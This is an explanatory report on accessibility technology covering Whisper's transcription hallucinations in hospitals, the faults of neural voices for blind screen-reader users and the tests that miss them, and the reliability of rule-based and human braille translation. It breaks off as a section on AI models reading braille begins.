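Hospitals used Whisper anyway, the Associated Press (AP) reported in October 2024. Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers for the AP article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. In one transcript, Whisper invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics". The article's examples show what Whisper could write, but they are not evidence that a patient received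 the wrong treatment.

The people AP interviewed gave much higher rates than *Careless Whisper* did. A University of Michigan researcher found invented text in eight of ten transcripts, and one developer found it in nearly all of 26,000. Recording length probably explains part of the difference. If every ten-second segment had an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, a ten-minute appointment would have a 57% chance of at least one.

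The medical company Nabla built a transcription tool on Whisper. Healthcare IT News' *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used the tool, and that it had transcribed about seven million visits. Nabla acknowledged that Whisper could hallucinate and said it was addressing the problem. OpenAI replied that it was working to reduce hallucinations and used researchers' findings in its updates, according to FMAI Hub's *Study Finds OpenAI’s Popular Transcription Tool ‘Whisper’ Hallucinates Text*.

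Nabla also erased the original recordings for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons", according to an AP report quoted in Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024). Deleting them protects patients' privacy, but a doctor who later doubts a sentence in the transcript cannot check it against the audio.

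## What do neural voices get wrong for blind listeners, and do the usual tests show it?

Neural voices sound more human than older synthetic voices, but they can skip words, misread numbers and start speaking too late for someone moving quickly through a menu. The usual tests often miss these faults. Most use sighted listeners and speech played at normal speed, and automatic tests can transcribe a misreading as the correct text.

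### What screen-reader users need

A blind person looking for one item in a menu may press the down arrow five times in two seconds. The voice has to start each item immediately and stop as soon as the person presses the next key. When the person checks a password, the voice must pronounce every character. Consistent pronunciation also helps, because someone listening to fast speech has little time to work out an unfamiliar version of a word.

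In 2014 and 2015, Google asked 90 daily screen-reader users in England, the United States and Spain about their needs. *Text-to-speech for individuals with vision loss*, by Podsiadło and Chahar, reports that the focus groups put clear speech first, including at high speed, and a short delay second. Participants said they would notice any delay, and that milliseconds lost while typing add up to hours and days over a working year. They also liked natural voices, as long as these were just as clear and quick. Experienced users preferred a voice that was always robotic to one meant to sound human that sometimes didn't.

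### How fast do blind people listen?

BotTalk's January 2026 blog post *The Accessibility Gap in Text-to-Speech*, credited to Samuel Proulx, who uses a screen reader, claims that blind users often listen at 800 to 900 words a minute or more. Researchers have measured much lower averages.

*Expanding a Large Inclusive Study of Human Listening Rates* (Bragg, Reinecke and Ladner, 2021) is the largest study, with 1,409 online volunteers, 268 of them visually impaired. Participants heard words and short sentences in Apple's "Alex" voice, then picked a word from a list of rhymes, answered a yes/no question or typed what they had heard. After each set of six questions, the speech got faster if they had answered all six correctly, apart from small typing errors, and slower if they had not.

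Visually impaired people averaged 301 words a minute and sighted people 297, compared with 120 to 180 for ordinary speech. The averages are close partly because fewer than half of the visually impaired participants used a screen reader, and those who did scored higher. Practice seemed to help young people most. In the researchers' statistical model, each extra year with a screen reader raised a 25-year-old's result by about 1.6 points on Apple's 100-point speed scale, and a 45-year-old's by about 0.4.

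Studies of experienced listeners come closer to Proulx's figure. *On the Intelligibility of Fast Synthesized Speech for Individuals with Early-Onset Blindness* (Stent, Syrdal and Mishra, 2011) tested four synthesizers with people who had been blind from an early age. According to a summary of the paper, participants transcribed at least half the words correctly at 500 words a minute with every synthesizer, and over 80% with one formant voice. In *Reviewing Speech Input with Audio*, blind participants preferred speeds from 250 to 780 words a minute, though a preferred speed doesn't show how much a person understands.

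In the German study *Experience-Related Structural Changes of Degenerated Occipital White Matter in Late-Blind Humans*, people who had lost their sight later in life repeated sentences played at 16 syllables a second, about three times the normal speed. English has roughly one and a half syllables per word, so this is about 640 words a minute. They got an average of 51% of the words right, with individual scores from 0 to 93%, while untrained sighted people averaged 11%. Another German study, Moos and Trouvain's *Comprehension of Ultra-Fast Speech* (2007), tested blind listeners at up to 22 syllables a second, or about 880 words a minute.

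Some experts may therefore listen as fast as Proulx describes, especially to familiar menus, where they don't need every word. But the measured results don't support 800 to 900 words a minute as a typical speed for blind people. The measurements also used older synthetic voices, so they can't show how well anyone understands a modern neural voice at 500 words a minute.

### One user's trial of two neural voices

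Proulx connected two neural systems, Supertonic and Kitten TTS, to a test version of the screen reader NVDA. He chose them because their developers advertised them as fast and able to run on an ordinary processor. Both were too slow. They also skipped words, misread numbers, cut off short utterances and ignored punctuation cues, errors that Proulx considers unacceptable in a screen reader. He reports that other neural models, including Kokoro, are worse in the same ways.

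He gives no counts, so his trial can't show how often a user would meet each fault. Controlled studies confirm some of the faults in other neural systems, but they also show that a neural voice doesn't have to be slow. In *Compact Neural TTS Voices for Accessibility*, Jain, Murphy and colleagues (2025) describe a voice Apple designed for this purpose. It takes up 18 megabytes and has an average delay of 13 milliseconds on a recent Apple device, about half the delay of the larger system it was based on. The paper doesn't report how often the voice skips or misreads anything.

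### Why these faults occur

**Skipped words.** A formant voice generates each speech sound in a list in turn. Many neural voices instead predict the next fraction of a second of audio from the text and the audio so far, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Nothing forces such a network to move through the text one word at a time, so it may jump ahead or repeat a phrase. Other networks first predict how long each sound or sentence should last, and they squeeze or lose some words if the prediction is too short.

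Long passages can make this worse. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) tested several systems by having them read English passages in one go and transcribing the result with automatic speech recognition. CosyVoice3's word error rate rose from 7.5% on passages of about 250 words to 38.8% on passages of about 450, while VoxCPM2's stayed between 2% and 4.3%. Software can avoid the problem by splitting a text into sentences, but the voice then has less context for choosing pronunciation and emphasis.

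Some neural voices choose randomly among likely sounds, so an error may appear in one reading and not in another. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) used F5-TTS to produce eight versions of each of 500 sentences. A speech recogniser missed 1.5% of the words in a single version, but only 0.6% in every one of the eight. Kokoro, which they also tested, always produces the same audio from the same text and voice, so this fault depends on the system's design.

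Text-to-speech systems that use hand-written rules can misread an expression such as "1/2", but they do so consistently, and a programmer can correct the rules. A neural network learns from examples and may produce a different number altogether. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, describe a network that might read the end of 1,234,567 as "five hundred seventy six" for no obvious reason.

**Clipped short utterances.** Neural voices can cut off the ends of short utterances, such as "OK", "checked" or a single letter, which screen readers often announce. Developers train most of these voices on recordings of whole sentences, so the networks have probably had too few short examples to predict their length correctly. When the end of "b" or "d" is missing, listeners have very little to tell them apart.

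Neural voices can ignore punctuation. A formant voice can use a rule that adds the same pause at every comma. A neural voice is trained on recordings of people, who don't pause at every comma and sometimes pause where there is none, so it learns that punctuation only makes a pause more likely. That may suit a novel, but someone checking a contract or a line of computer code needs to know where the marks are.

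Many neural voices can't start speaking until they have the whole phrase, because natural intonation depends on how a sentence ends. Kitten TTS must also generate all the audio for a phrase before it can play any of it. Supertonic can play audio as it becomes available, but it still needs the whole piece of text first. Screen-reader users interrupt speech constantly, so much of this processing is wasted.

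Neural voices can be unclear at high speed because they are mostly trained on people talking at a normal speed. Speeding up the finished audio shortens everything equally, including the brief details that distinguish "b" from "p", and keeps any slurring in the original. A formant voice can calculate each sound for the chosen speed. Moos and Trouvain found that blind listeners understood fast formant speech better than speeded-up human speech, while sighted listeners understood the human speech better. The blind participants used synthetic voices every day, so practice may explain much of the difference. Stent and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between types of synthesizer, although one formant voice did far better than the others.

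### Why many blind people keep formant voices

Many English-speaking screen-reader users prefer Eloquence, a formant voice last updated in 2003. It starts speaking immediately, stays clear at high speed and lets users adjust settings such as pitch and breathiness. A screen reader can also change the voice to signal that text is bold or part of a heading. The neural voices Kitten TTS and Supertonic offer only basic speed control, and Proulx found that the effect of this control varied between voices and from one utterance to the next.

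Keeping Eloquence running is getting harder. It is a 32-bit program, and NVDA is moving to 64 bits, so volunteers have had to write software to connect the two. Apple uses a similar workaround to offer the voice on its devices. According to Proulx, Eloquence also has known security flaws that nobody can fix.

The main free alternative, eSpeak NG, supports hundreds of languages, but it is based on a program written in 1995 and seems to have only one or two active maintainers. Some of its pronunciation rules came from Wikipedia articles, without help from people who speak the language. Neural voices also have maintenance problems. Kitten TTS needed about 103 extra software packages and Supertonic just over 30. A security flaw in any of them could be serious, because a screen reader has access to everything on the computer.

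### Where neural voices are useful

A voice too slow for menus may still be pleasant for a three-hour book. In the Google study, participants wanted natural voices for leisure reading and found them less tiring. They still ranked text-to-speech (TTS) well below human narrators, and all said they used it for books only when no recorded audiobook was available. People who have recently lost their sight also tend to prefer human-like voices at ordinary speeds.

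Neural voices matter differently to people who speak through a device. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), which includes a survey of 53 such people, points out that colleagues and strangers come to know them by the device's voice, yet they have long had only a few voices to choose from. A neural system can also build a clearer voice from recordings of someone whose speech is hard to understand. In listening tests for *An Evaluation Framework for Text-to-Speech Voice Reconstruction* (2026), all the neural systems ranked above the original recordings for intelligibility when the speaker was hard to understand. When listeners judged the reconstruction of the person's voice, only two systems still ranked above the recordings. The others seem to have made the speech clearer but lost some of the speaker's character.

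A third use is audio description, in which a narrator describes what is happening on screen in the gaps between dialogue. A synthetic narrator could make this affordable for more programmes. In 2024, the Royal National Institute of Blind People (RNIB), a British charity, studied the idea in *Synthetic Speech for Audio Description*. The 37 participants, 27 of them registered as blind, watched six television clips of one to two minutes each. The researchers didn't tell them at first that the voices were synthetic.

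Participants rated each voice from 0 to 10 on four points: how easy it was to understand, how natural it sounded, whether its timing and emphasis suited the programme, and whether its emotional tone did. The researchers averaged the four ratings and multiplied by ten to get a score out of 100. The overall average was 75.5, an A on the study's grading scale. The voice scored highest in a documentary about Russia's neighbours, at 82.8, and lowest in a rugby match, at 68.6. For the rugby match, nine people's ratings put the voice in the "human-like" grade, while eight people's gave it an F.

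People's ratings had little to do with whether they wanted synthetic description. The 20 who would not use it gave an average rating of 73.8, close to the 77.5 from the 17 who would. Some objected on principle, for instance because narrators might lose work. In a separate focus group of seven blind people, participants thought the rugby voice sounded bored. One fondly remembered a human describer who laughed when something unexpected happened in a theatre.

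The study makes a reasonable case for synthetic voices in factual programmes, but it had no human-voiced clips for comparison, and its clips were too short to show whether a voice becomes tiring over a whole film. The researchers also didn't check whether participants had understood the descriptions. One focus group member thought they had understood "98–99%" of the time, but a listener who can't see the screen may not notice a misread name or number.

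### Naturalness scores

Developers usually judge a voice by its mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings. *TTSDS2* (2025) describes the standard procedure, in which listeners hear separate audio samples and rate each from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). If several voices score near the top, researchers may ask listeners to compare two samples for naturalness on a scale from −3 to +3.

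Apple's compact voice had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.09, compared with 4.19 for the larger system and 4.51 for human recordings. The scores came from 45 native English speakers who rated 1,500 sentences. They support Apple's claim that shrinking the system did little harm to its sound, but they don't show whether the voice read numbers correctly or whether listeners could follow it at three times normal speed.

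*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) notes that researchers very often test the naturalness of single sentences without any particular use in mind. Even for ordinary conversation, people don't always prefer the voice that sounds more human. In *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of actors with speech from six commercial systems. Listeners judged the synthetic voice more human in 19% of comparisons, but would rather talk to it in 36%. The researchers also tested three programs that estimate naturalness automatically. None predicted which voice people preferred, and two tended to give better scores to voices that listeners found less human.

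### Nonsense sentences

Researchers can test whether speech is clear by asking people to write down sentences such as "The green week drank the door". The grammar is normal, but the words are so unlikely together that listeners can't guess one they missed. The share of words they get wrong is a word error rate (WER) for the voice and the listener together. Bragg and colleagues' rhyme questions work similarly, because "went", "sent" and "tent" differ only in their first sound.

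This is a good way to find slurred or missing sounds, and researchers can repeat it at any speed. But it takes many listeners, and the sentences normally contain only common words with one pronunciation, so a voice could score perfectly and still misread a date or a surname. In tests with blind people, a participant's screen reader may also talk over the recording, so Bragg and colleagues put a one-second pause before each sample.

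### Round-trip tests

Most developers now use a round-trip test, which needs no listeners. A synthetic voice reads a text, speech recognition software transcribes the audio, and a program calculates the word error rate against the original. Developers can easily run the test on thousands of sentences, but the result depends on the recogniser as well as the voice.

Suppose a voice reads the leaflet instruction "Take 1.5 mg at night" as "Take fifteen milligrams at night". The sentence may sound perfectly natural, so a listener who hasn't seen the leaflet could give it a 5. If the recogniser writes "Take 15 mg at night", the round-trip test counts one wrong word out of five, although the dose is ten times too high.

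The result also depends on how the program treats the decimal point. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) explains that a widely used program for normalising English text removes a full stop only if no number follows it, so it treats "1.5" and "15" as different. A simpler program that deletes all punctuation would turn "1.5" into "15" and find no error when comparing the two.

Recognisers can also hide mistakes by using context. If the voice slurs "fifteen" so badly that a listener can't tell it from "fifty", the recogniser still has to write one of them. When it guesses right, the slurred word counts as correct. Even when it doesn't have to guess, the recogniser can miss a wrong pronunciation that has the same spelling as the right one. If the voice reads "lead pipe" as "leed pipe", the recogniser will probably still write "lead pipe".

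Luo and Wan (2026) measured this effect in *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors*. They had a neural voice read Chinese news and chose 110 cases where a mistake seemed likely. Human reviewers found 55 wrong readings. In 46 of them, at least one speech recogniser still wrote the expected text. For example, the voice read the snooker score 13-11 as a range, "from thirteen to eleven", but the transcript showed a score.

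Luo and Wan then cut out the misread words and had them transcribed without the rest of the sentence. This exposed 18 of the 46 errors, which suggests that the surrounding words had helped to hide them. Of 97 hidden errors from two voices, Qwen3-ASR turned 40 back into acceptable text, while an older recogniser, Paraformer, did so with only two. A recogniser that is better at using context may therefore miss more of a voice's errors. Because the researchers picked difficult cases, the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary news.

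Conversely, a recogniser's own mistakes may be counted as the voice's errors. Borodin and colleagues checked for this with human recordings of their 500 test sentences. On these recordings, their main recogniser missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones. When two further recognisers checked the synthetic speech, the apparent error rate for very rare words fell from 10.1% to 3.4% for F5-TTS and from 13.4% to 4.7% for Kokoro.

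Some of the remaining errors were real, such as F5-TTS's "Phoebe", which all three recognisers transcribed as something like "fuby" or "pube". Others were only spelling differences, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy". Borodin and colleagues recommend asking listeners to settle such cases but had not yet done so. Leaving out the words a recogniser gets wrong in human speech would be a mistake, because the synthetic voices got these same words wrong most often.

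### Numbers, symbols and ambiguous spellings

*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* shows that a good round-trip score is little evidence that a system reads difficult text well. Its developers at Alibaba compared several systems on ordinary sentences and on a separate set of numbers, prices, abbreviations, codes and formulas. In the table, a lower WER is better, and the other columns give the percentage of English expressions that each system read acceptably.

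| System | WER, ordinary sentences | All difficult expressions | Numbers, dates and times | Codes and addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | 1.54% | 65.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 1.24% | 60.5% | 78.7% | 47.1% |
| CosyVoice3 | 2.21% | 54.2% | 70.2% | 37.4% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 48.6% | 61.8% | 42.0% |
| Dots.TTS | 1.30% | 46.9% | 67.7% | 31.0% |
| LongCat-AudioDiT | 1.50% | 7.4% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

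Human recordings of the ordinary sentences had a WER of 2.14%, so LongCat-AudioDiT did better than people on the round-trip test, even though it failed on nearly every number. The codes included version numbers and email addresses, which screen-reader users often need to hear exactly. A finished product may do better than the table suggests if other software writes out the numbers as words before the text reaches the voice. The scores are approximate because a language model judged the readings from ASR transcripts and could have missed errors that the recogniser had corrected.

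Commercial products have similar trouble. *CN-NewsTTS Bench* (Luo, 2026) tested seven of them on unedited, news-style Chinese sentences. Three speech recognisers transcribed the output, and a reading counted as correct if at least two of them produced an accepted version. The best product, Volcano, read 87.9% of 992 expressions correctly, compared with 75.6% for Microsoft's Azure, 60.4% for Google and 24.4% for Amazon's Polly. On sports scores, Volcano got 99.6% right and Google none. The errors on scores came mostly from reading the hyphen as the "to" of a range. The test counts unclear cases as failures, and all 242 of Azure's failures were unclear cases rather than confirmed misreadings.

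Neural voices no longer have to be weak at choosing the right words for a number. Li and Sproat invented six languages with different ways of naming numbers, gave AI models a few dozen examples from each and tested them on 500 new numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, but Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in most of the languages. The researchers traced its few errors in the others to bugs in their own test. A publisher could use such a model to write out every number before a neural voice reads a book. The model would suit a screen reader poorly, because a screen reader has to respond to a keystroke within milliseconds and often without an internet connection.

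Ambiguous spellings matter less in English than in many other languages. *C3* (2025) cites a count of nine ambiguous spellings among the 2,000 most common English words, compared with at least 688 in Chinese. In Tagalog, accent marks would show which word is meant, but people usually leave them out. *TDR* (2026) tested a neural voice on 13 ambiguous Tagalog words in different sentences, and human listeners found the wrong pronunciation in 35.7% of clips. When a language model first restored the missing accents, the error rate fell to 12.4%.

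*SpeechSplice* (2026) describes a Japanese test in which a neural voice misread 45 of 160 sentences containing characters with more than one reading. The researchers deliberately included many rare readings, so the error rate in everyday text would be lower. Such tests are small because someone has to know the intended pronunciation in advance, but they are still far more informative about misreadings than an average naturalness score.

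### Fast playback and blind listeners

None of these pronunciation tests reports results for speech at screen-reader speeds or for blind listeners. Apple's paper doesn't either, although it is about a voice for accessibility. The studies of fast listening used older voices and mostly tested ordinary words and sentences. A developer therefore can't tell from published scores whether a screen-reader user would correctly hear "1.5" spoken by a neural voice at 400 words a minute.

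*Audo-Sight* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for blind people, measures how fast the assistant's speech can play without running out of text. This would reveal awkward gaps, but not whether the words are clear. The Google study tested intelligibility a decade ago, with 90 participants listening at different speaking rates, but Podsiadło and Chahar's paper reports only which voices people liked.

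A screen-reader developer could run a small version of the missing test without much equipment. Experienced users would listen at their usual speed to single letters, prices, names and menu items in both a neural voice and a formant voice, then type what they heard. The developer would also need to measure the delay before each sound and play some items several times, since a voice may read a price correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

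## How reliable is rule-based braille translation?

Most print-to-braille software applies hand-written rules and uses no machine learning. It makes few mistakes in ordinary English text, but more with names, unusual symbols, mathematics and page layout, and when converting typed braille into print. Unlike many neural voices, it gives the same output every time for the same input, and a programmer can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it.

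### How translation tables work

The free translator Liblouis stores its rules in text files called tables. Each rule consists of a command, some print characters and the braille that replaces them. The numbers stand for dots, which run from 1 to 3 down the left side of a cell and from 4 to 6 down the right. The manual for Liblouis (2025) gives this example:

`always world 456-2456`

The rule replaces "world" with the two cells ⠸⠺ wherever those letters appear. Other commands limit a rule to whole words, or to the beginning, middle or end of a word.

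The software works through the text from left to right and applies the longest rule that fits at each point, so a long rule can act as an exception to a shorter one. For example, braille has a contraction for "mother", which Sullivan notes is right in "grandmotherly" but wrong in "chemotherapy". Liblouis' *Unified English Braille Code (Grade 2)*, an older table, prevents this error with a rule for "chemo". That rule uses up the "mo", so the contraction for "mother" can't apply, and the software uses the sign for "the" and spells out "rapy". Without the "chemo" rule, the braille would read "che-mother-apy".

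Some contractions need a long list of exceptions. Unified English Braille (UEB) uses a sign for "be" at the start of a word only if those letters form the first syllable, as in "bedazzle". The older table applies the sign to any word that begins with "be", except for listed words such as "belfry", "Belfast", "Belgium" and "Beijing". If a surname isn't on the list, the software may contract it wrongly.

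The official code also relies partly on lists. An appendix to the International Council on English Braille's *Rules of Unified English Braille* (2013), an earlier edition of the rulebook, lists the longer words in which a transcriber may shorten "about", including "gadabout" and "layabout". A transcriber can normally still shorten a listed word when it has an added "s", but "abouts" is one of three exceptions.

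### Rules that depend on sound or meaning

The older American code was written for human transcribers. In the late 1970s Dick Evensen, a braille reader who chaired the committee in charge of that code, asked Sullivan which rules gave programmers the most trouble. Sullivan put the "natural pause" rule first. The contractions for "to", "into" and "by" had to join the next word without a space, unless a natural pause separated them. In "What trouble have you gotten into this time?", a person can hear a slight break after "into", but a program can't detect it from the spelling.

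The Braille Authority of North America, which sets braille standards for the United States and Canada, dropped the requirement in 1980. Some transcribers vowed to keep the old rule because they thought that joining words from different phrases would confuse readers. According to Sullivan, readers accepted the change, and the British code made the same change within a few years. Paths to Literacy's *UEB "Cheat Sheet"* (2012) shows that UEB later dropped all three contractions.

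Opponents of such changes complained that the changes served computers instead of readers. Sullivan replies that easier translation means more braille for people to read. His company benefits from rules that are easy to program, but braille really was in short supply. In the 1970s more blind children were entering ordinary American schools. These schools needed classroom materials faster than the braille printers could supply them, so they accepted some errors in return for speed.

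Sullivan also reports the view that a minor translation error bothers an experienced reader no more than a misprint in a newspaper. This seems fair for "che-mother-apy", since all the letters are still there, but it doesn't hold for errors that produce a different word or number.

Some UEB rules still depend on syllables. For instance, the sign for "sh" is wrong in "monkshood" because the "s" and the "h" belong to different syllables. Liblouis can avoid this mistake by using a hyphenation table that divides "monkshood" correctly. Human transcribers don't always know a word's pronunciation or syllables either, and ICEB's rulebook has guidelines for those cases.

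### The 2026 assessment

A committee of the Braille Authority of North America tracks faults in translation software and updated its *Summary of Progress and Remaining Challenges In UEB Electronic Braille Translation* in April 2026. The committee found very few contraction errors in Duxbury's translator and the products that use it. It also found that Liblouis had improved greatly since the early days of UEB, and that its remaining contraction errors were mainly in proper nouns and less common words. The committee gives no error counts, so its assessment can't show how many mistakes a reader would find in a novel.

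Rule-based translation usually handles ordinary letters, numbers and punctuation correctly, but symbols are less predictable. Many screen readers show only a full cell, ⠿, for a symbol they can't translate. The committee's examples include the biohazard sign and the fraction one-sixteenth written as a single character, so a reader could miss a measurement. VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, often gives the symbol's name instead.

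Braille translation programs handle symbols differently. Duxbury's program translates ♦ as "black diamond", but for ☸ it gives only the Unicode number, "u+2638". BrailleBlaster writes "wheel of dharma" for ☸. Both programs turn emoji into long strings of characters that don't help the reader, so someone has to replace them by hand.

UEB has no agreed symbols for emoji, so better programming alone won't solve the emoji problem. According to *Spring 2026* (2026), the minutes of the Braille Authority of North America's May board meeting, the code's maintainers had yet to address seven requests dating back to 2017. The board ranked symbols for the most common emoji second among these requests, after signs for crossed-out text.

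Missing formatting can also change a number. If a writer types "102" and formats the "2" as a superscript to make ten squared, a screen reader doesn't show the superscript in braille, and the reader gets 102. On Windows, screen readers that use Liblouis do show the superscript if the writer uses the special characters ² or ³.

Support for mathematics varies widely. *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics* (2026) notes that most of the world's mathematical braille codes have little or no software support. VoiceOver can display Nemeth Code if the material has the right markup, but it reliably accepts typed mathematics only in a braille calculator that Apple released in September 2025. In spring 2025, JAWS, a screen reader for Windows, made mathematics easier to read and write in Microsoft Word. It also lets users switch between Nemeth Code and UEB. TalkBack, Google's screen reader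 for Android, had no support when the committee last checked.

Even a correctly translated equation can be confusing on a braille display. The board discussed equations that span several lines in print but don't always break in the right places on a display, leaving readers unsure how the parts fit together.

### From braille back to print

Many blind people type in braille on a keyboard with one key for each dot, and software converts it to print for sighted readers. Liblouis' developers say this back-translation is harder than translating print into braille, because many braille codes leave out information that a human reader can fill in. A braille cell can also have several meanings, and the software has to determine which one applies. In a Liblouis test file, ⠒ is a colon at the end of "a:", "con" at the start of "cona" and "cc" in the middle of "acca".

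Rule-based translation can get web addresses wrong. The correct braille for "http://" is ⠓⠞⠞⠏⠒⠸⠌⠸⠌, in which ⠒ is the colon and each ⠸⠌ is a slash. Systems that use Liblouis turn it into "httpcc//", so an address typed correctly in braille won't work. The software probably reads ⠒ as "cc", its meaning in the middle of a word, because there are other cells on both sides.

Liblouis can hide a typist's mistake when it translates braille into print. In UEB, the correct braille for "1st" is ⠼⠁⠎⠞, with "s" and "t" spelled out, because contractions aren't allowed straight after a numeral. Someone may instead type ⠼⠁⠌, using the sign for "st", which should be a fraction line after a number, as in ⠼⠑⠌⠓ for ⅝. Liblouis still prints "1st" and then shows the correct braille on the display. The sighted recipient gets the right text, but the typist may never learn why the sign was wrong.

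The committee considers braille-to-print translation mostly reliable in VoiceOver and in devices that use Duxbury's translator. Liblouis, which handles this task in JAWS, NVDA and TalkBack, has improved but has more left to fix. VoiceOver offers a choice of translation tables, and the committee gets better results from Apple's "system" table than from the Liblouis one.

Some people switch to uncontracted braille or listen to speech to check how the software has translated their typing. The committee worries they will conclude that contracted braille is unreliable, when the programming is at fault.

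### Why a round-trip test can miss an error

As with synthetic voices, developers can run a round-trip test on braille software, translating print into braille and back. This can fail, for example, with the name of Selvas BLV, a company that makes braille devices.

In contracted braille, "bl" is short for "blind". It can also begin a longer word, as long as "blind" isn't followed by a vowel or "y", so "blfold" means "blindfold". To write the actual letters "bl" before a consonant, the writer must put a Grade 1 indicator, ⠰, in front of them. Without it, the name "BLV" reads as "BLINDV". In the table, ⠠⠠ marks a word in capitals.

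| Braille | Meaning under UEB rules | Liblouis' translation |
|---|---|---|
| ⠰⠠⠠⠃⠇⠧ | BLV | BLV |
| ⠠⠠⠃⠇⠧ | BLINDV | BLV |

When Liblouis translates "BLV" from print, it leaves out the indicator, so a braille reader gets "BLINDV". When it translates that braille back to print, it doesn't apply the rule about "blind" and produces "BLV". The second error cancels the first, so a round-trip test detects neither. The committee describes both errors but doesn't discuss round-trip tests, so the conclusion about them is this report's inference.

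Starting the test with correct braille would expose the fault. Liblouis turns ⠰⠠⠠⠃⠇⠧ into "BLV" and then into ⠠⠠⠃⠇⠧, which doesn't match the original. Another solution is to use a different program to translate the braille back into print. Devices that use Duxbury's translator correctly turn ⠠⠠⠃⠇⠧ into "BLINDV". However, two programs could make the same mistake.

Round-trip tests can also report errors when the braille is correct. The Liblouis test file records that the software translated ":)" correctly into braille but couldn't translate it back into print. A tester who saw only the final text might think the braille was wrong.

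The safest check is to compare the braille with a version known to be correct. Liblouis' *Automated Testing of Translation Tables* describes a test that does this, in which the print must produce the expected braille and the braille must translate back to the original print. "BLV" would fail the first part. But someone who knows the code has to write the expected braille, and the test covers only the words that person thought to include.

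The same limitation affects how developers fix errors. Liblouis adds the indicator correctly to "Bldg." (building) because somebody programmed that sequence. The committee presumes nobody has yet done so for the newer name "BLV". It recommends programming the general rule instead, which would also cover names that don't exist yet.

### Formatting

According to Sullivan, the average transcriber who uses translation software spends most of their time on layout. Print can show a heading through its size, colour or position, while braille has to use blank lines, indents and centring. A program can easily copy the words of a heading without identifying them as one.

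Translation is easier if the original file labels its headings, lists and other parts, but Sullivan notes that most print documents don't have them labeled. A person then has to decide what each part is. If that person gets it wrong, the reader may struggle to find the next exercise on a worksheet even if every word is correct.

UEB also has rules about where to divide a web address that doesn't fit on one line, and the part after the break may need a new indicator to show how to read it. The committee reports that transcribers have to do this by hand, so documents with many links take them longer. At the May meeting, a board member also reported that the translation program Braille2000 misplaces the signs for italics.

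### Proofreaders and certified transcribers

In the United States, the Library of Congress certifies braille transcribers and proofreaders. According to the National Library Service's *Braille Education*, the National Federation of the Blind runs the courses, which cover literary braille, mathematics and music. The federation's proofreading course teaches people to find and correct errors and to write constructive reports for transcribers.

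To qualify in literary braille, candidates transcribe 35 braille pages of their own choice, usually from a book, and need 80 points out of 100. Washington State Correctional Industries' *Braille Certification* (2023) states that each error lowers the score by two points. A candidate can make up to ten errors, or one every three and a half pages, and still pass. The text can't come from a textbook, so the certificate is weaker evidence that someone can lay out a science worksheet.

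Washington State Correctional Industries calls this certificate the minimum requirement for transcribing in the United States, but many schools have relied on staff without one.

### How accurate are people?

Herzberg (2006), in *The Quality of Brailled Instructional Materials Produced in Texas Public Schools*, asked school staff to transcribe two worksheets as they normally would for a student. Forty people did so in late 2005, and only eight of them were certified. The first worksheet had 235 words and needed 178 contractions. The transcriptions averaged 14.6 errors. Five had none, and the highest count was 38.

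Herzberg and a certified proofreader scored the work independently and agreed closely. The table shows the kinds of error in the first worksheet.

| Type of error | Transcriptions affected, out of 40 | Average number in those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Added or missing letters or words | 30 | 4.4 |
| Formatting | 26 | 7.4 |
| Signs for capitals, numbers or italics | 19 | 1.2 |
| Spacing | 18 | 2.7 |
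| Punctuation | 10 | 1.0 |
| Wrongly formed characters | 6 | 1.3 |
| Contractions | 6 | 6.8 |
| Erasures a reader could feel | 1 | 2.0 |

These figures amount to about 190 formatting errors and 40 contraction errors, although the 40 transcriptions needed more than 7,000 contractions in total. Translation software probably helped, since 32 of the 40 people used it. The study therefore mostly measures how well people did with the software's help, and it can't show whether people or software make more errors.

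Many of the errors were unlikely to mislead anyone. For example, twenty-eight people added blanks for the student's name and the date, which the formatting rules for braille exercises forbid. Others could have caused confusion. One transcription had "chat" instead of "what", another had "shall" instead of "she", and a third left out a sentence.

Regular practice seemed to matter more than certification. People who mainly prepared materials averaged 9.3 errors, while those who mainly taught averaged 23.4. People who spent more hours transcribing each week tended to make fewer errors (correlation of −0.52). The eight certified staff averaged 8.75 errors, and four of them made none. The others averaged 16.1, but with so few certified people, the difference was not statistically significant.

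Most participants didn't realise how many mistakes they had made. Thirty-six of the 40 had proofread their work, and 34 of the 37 who rated their own braille called it good or excellent. In Herzberg's wider survey of school staff, fewer than one in five regularly had someone else check their materials.

Five teachers of visually impaired students, one of whom read braille herself, then examined six of the transcriptions. They thought the errors would make some material illegible for some students and harm their schoolwork, but Herzberg didn't test how well students could read the worksheets.

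The study is two decades old, and its participants used the American code that UEB has since replaced. A later study of mathematics worksheets, *Print to Braille* (2014), also found that quality varied. For most worksheets, neither certification nor job role made a significant difference to the accuracy of the Nemeth Code.

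## Can AI models read and write braille?

The best general-purpose AI models read uncontracted (Grade 1) braille fairly well when they receive it as text. They make far more mistakes with contracted (Grade 2) braille, the normal form for books, and with photographs of either kind. Much smaller models can read photographs of braille better than these models if developers train them for it. Training also helps models read Chinese braille, in which the same braille can stand for many different words.

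Two research groups published tests called BrailleBench in 2026. The first, released in August by a team led by Clemson University in the United States, gave models questions in braille text. The second, released in October by AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gave models photographs.

### Questions in braille text

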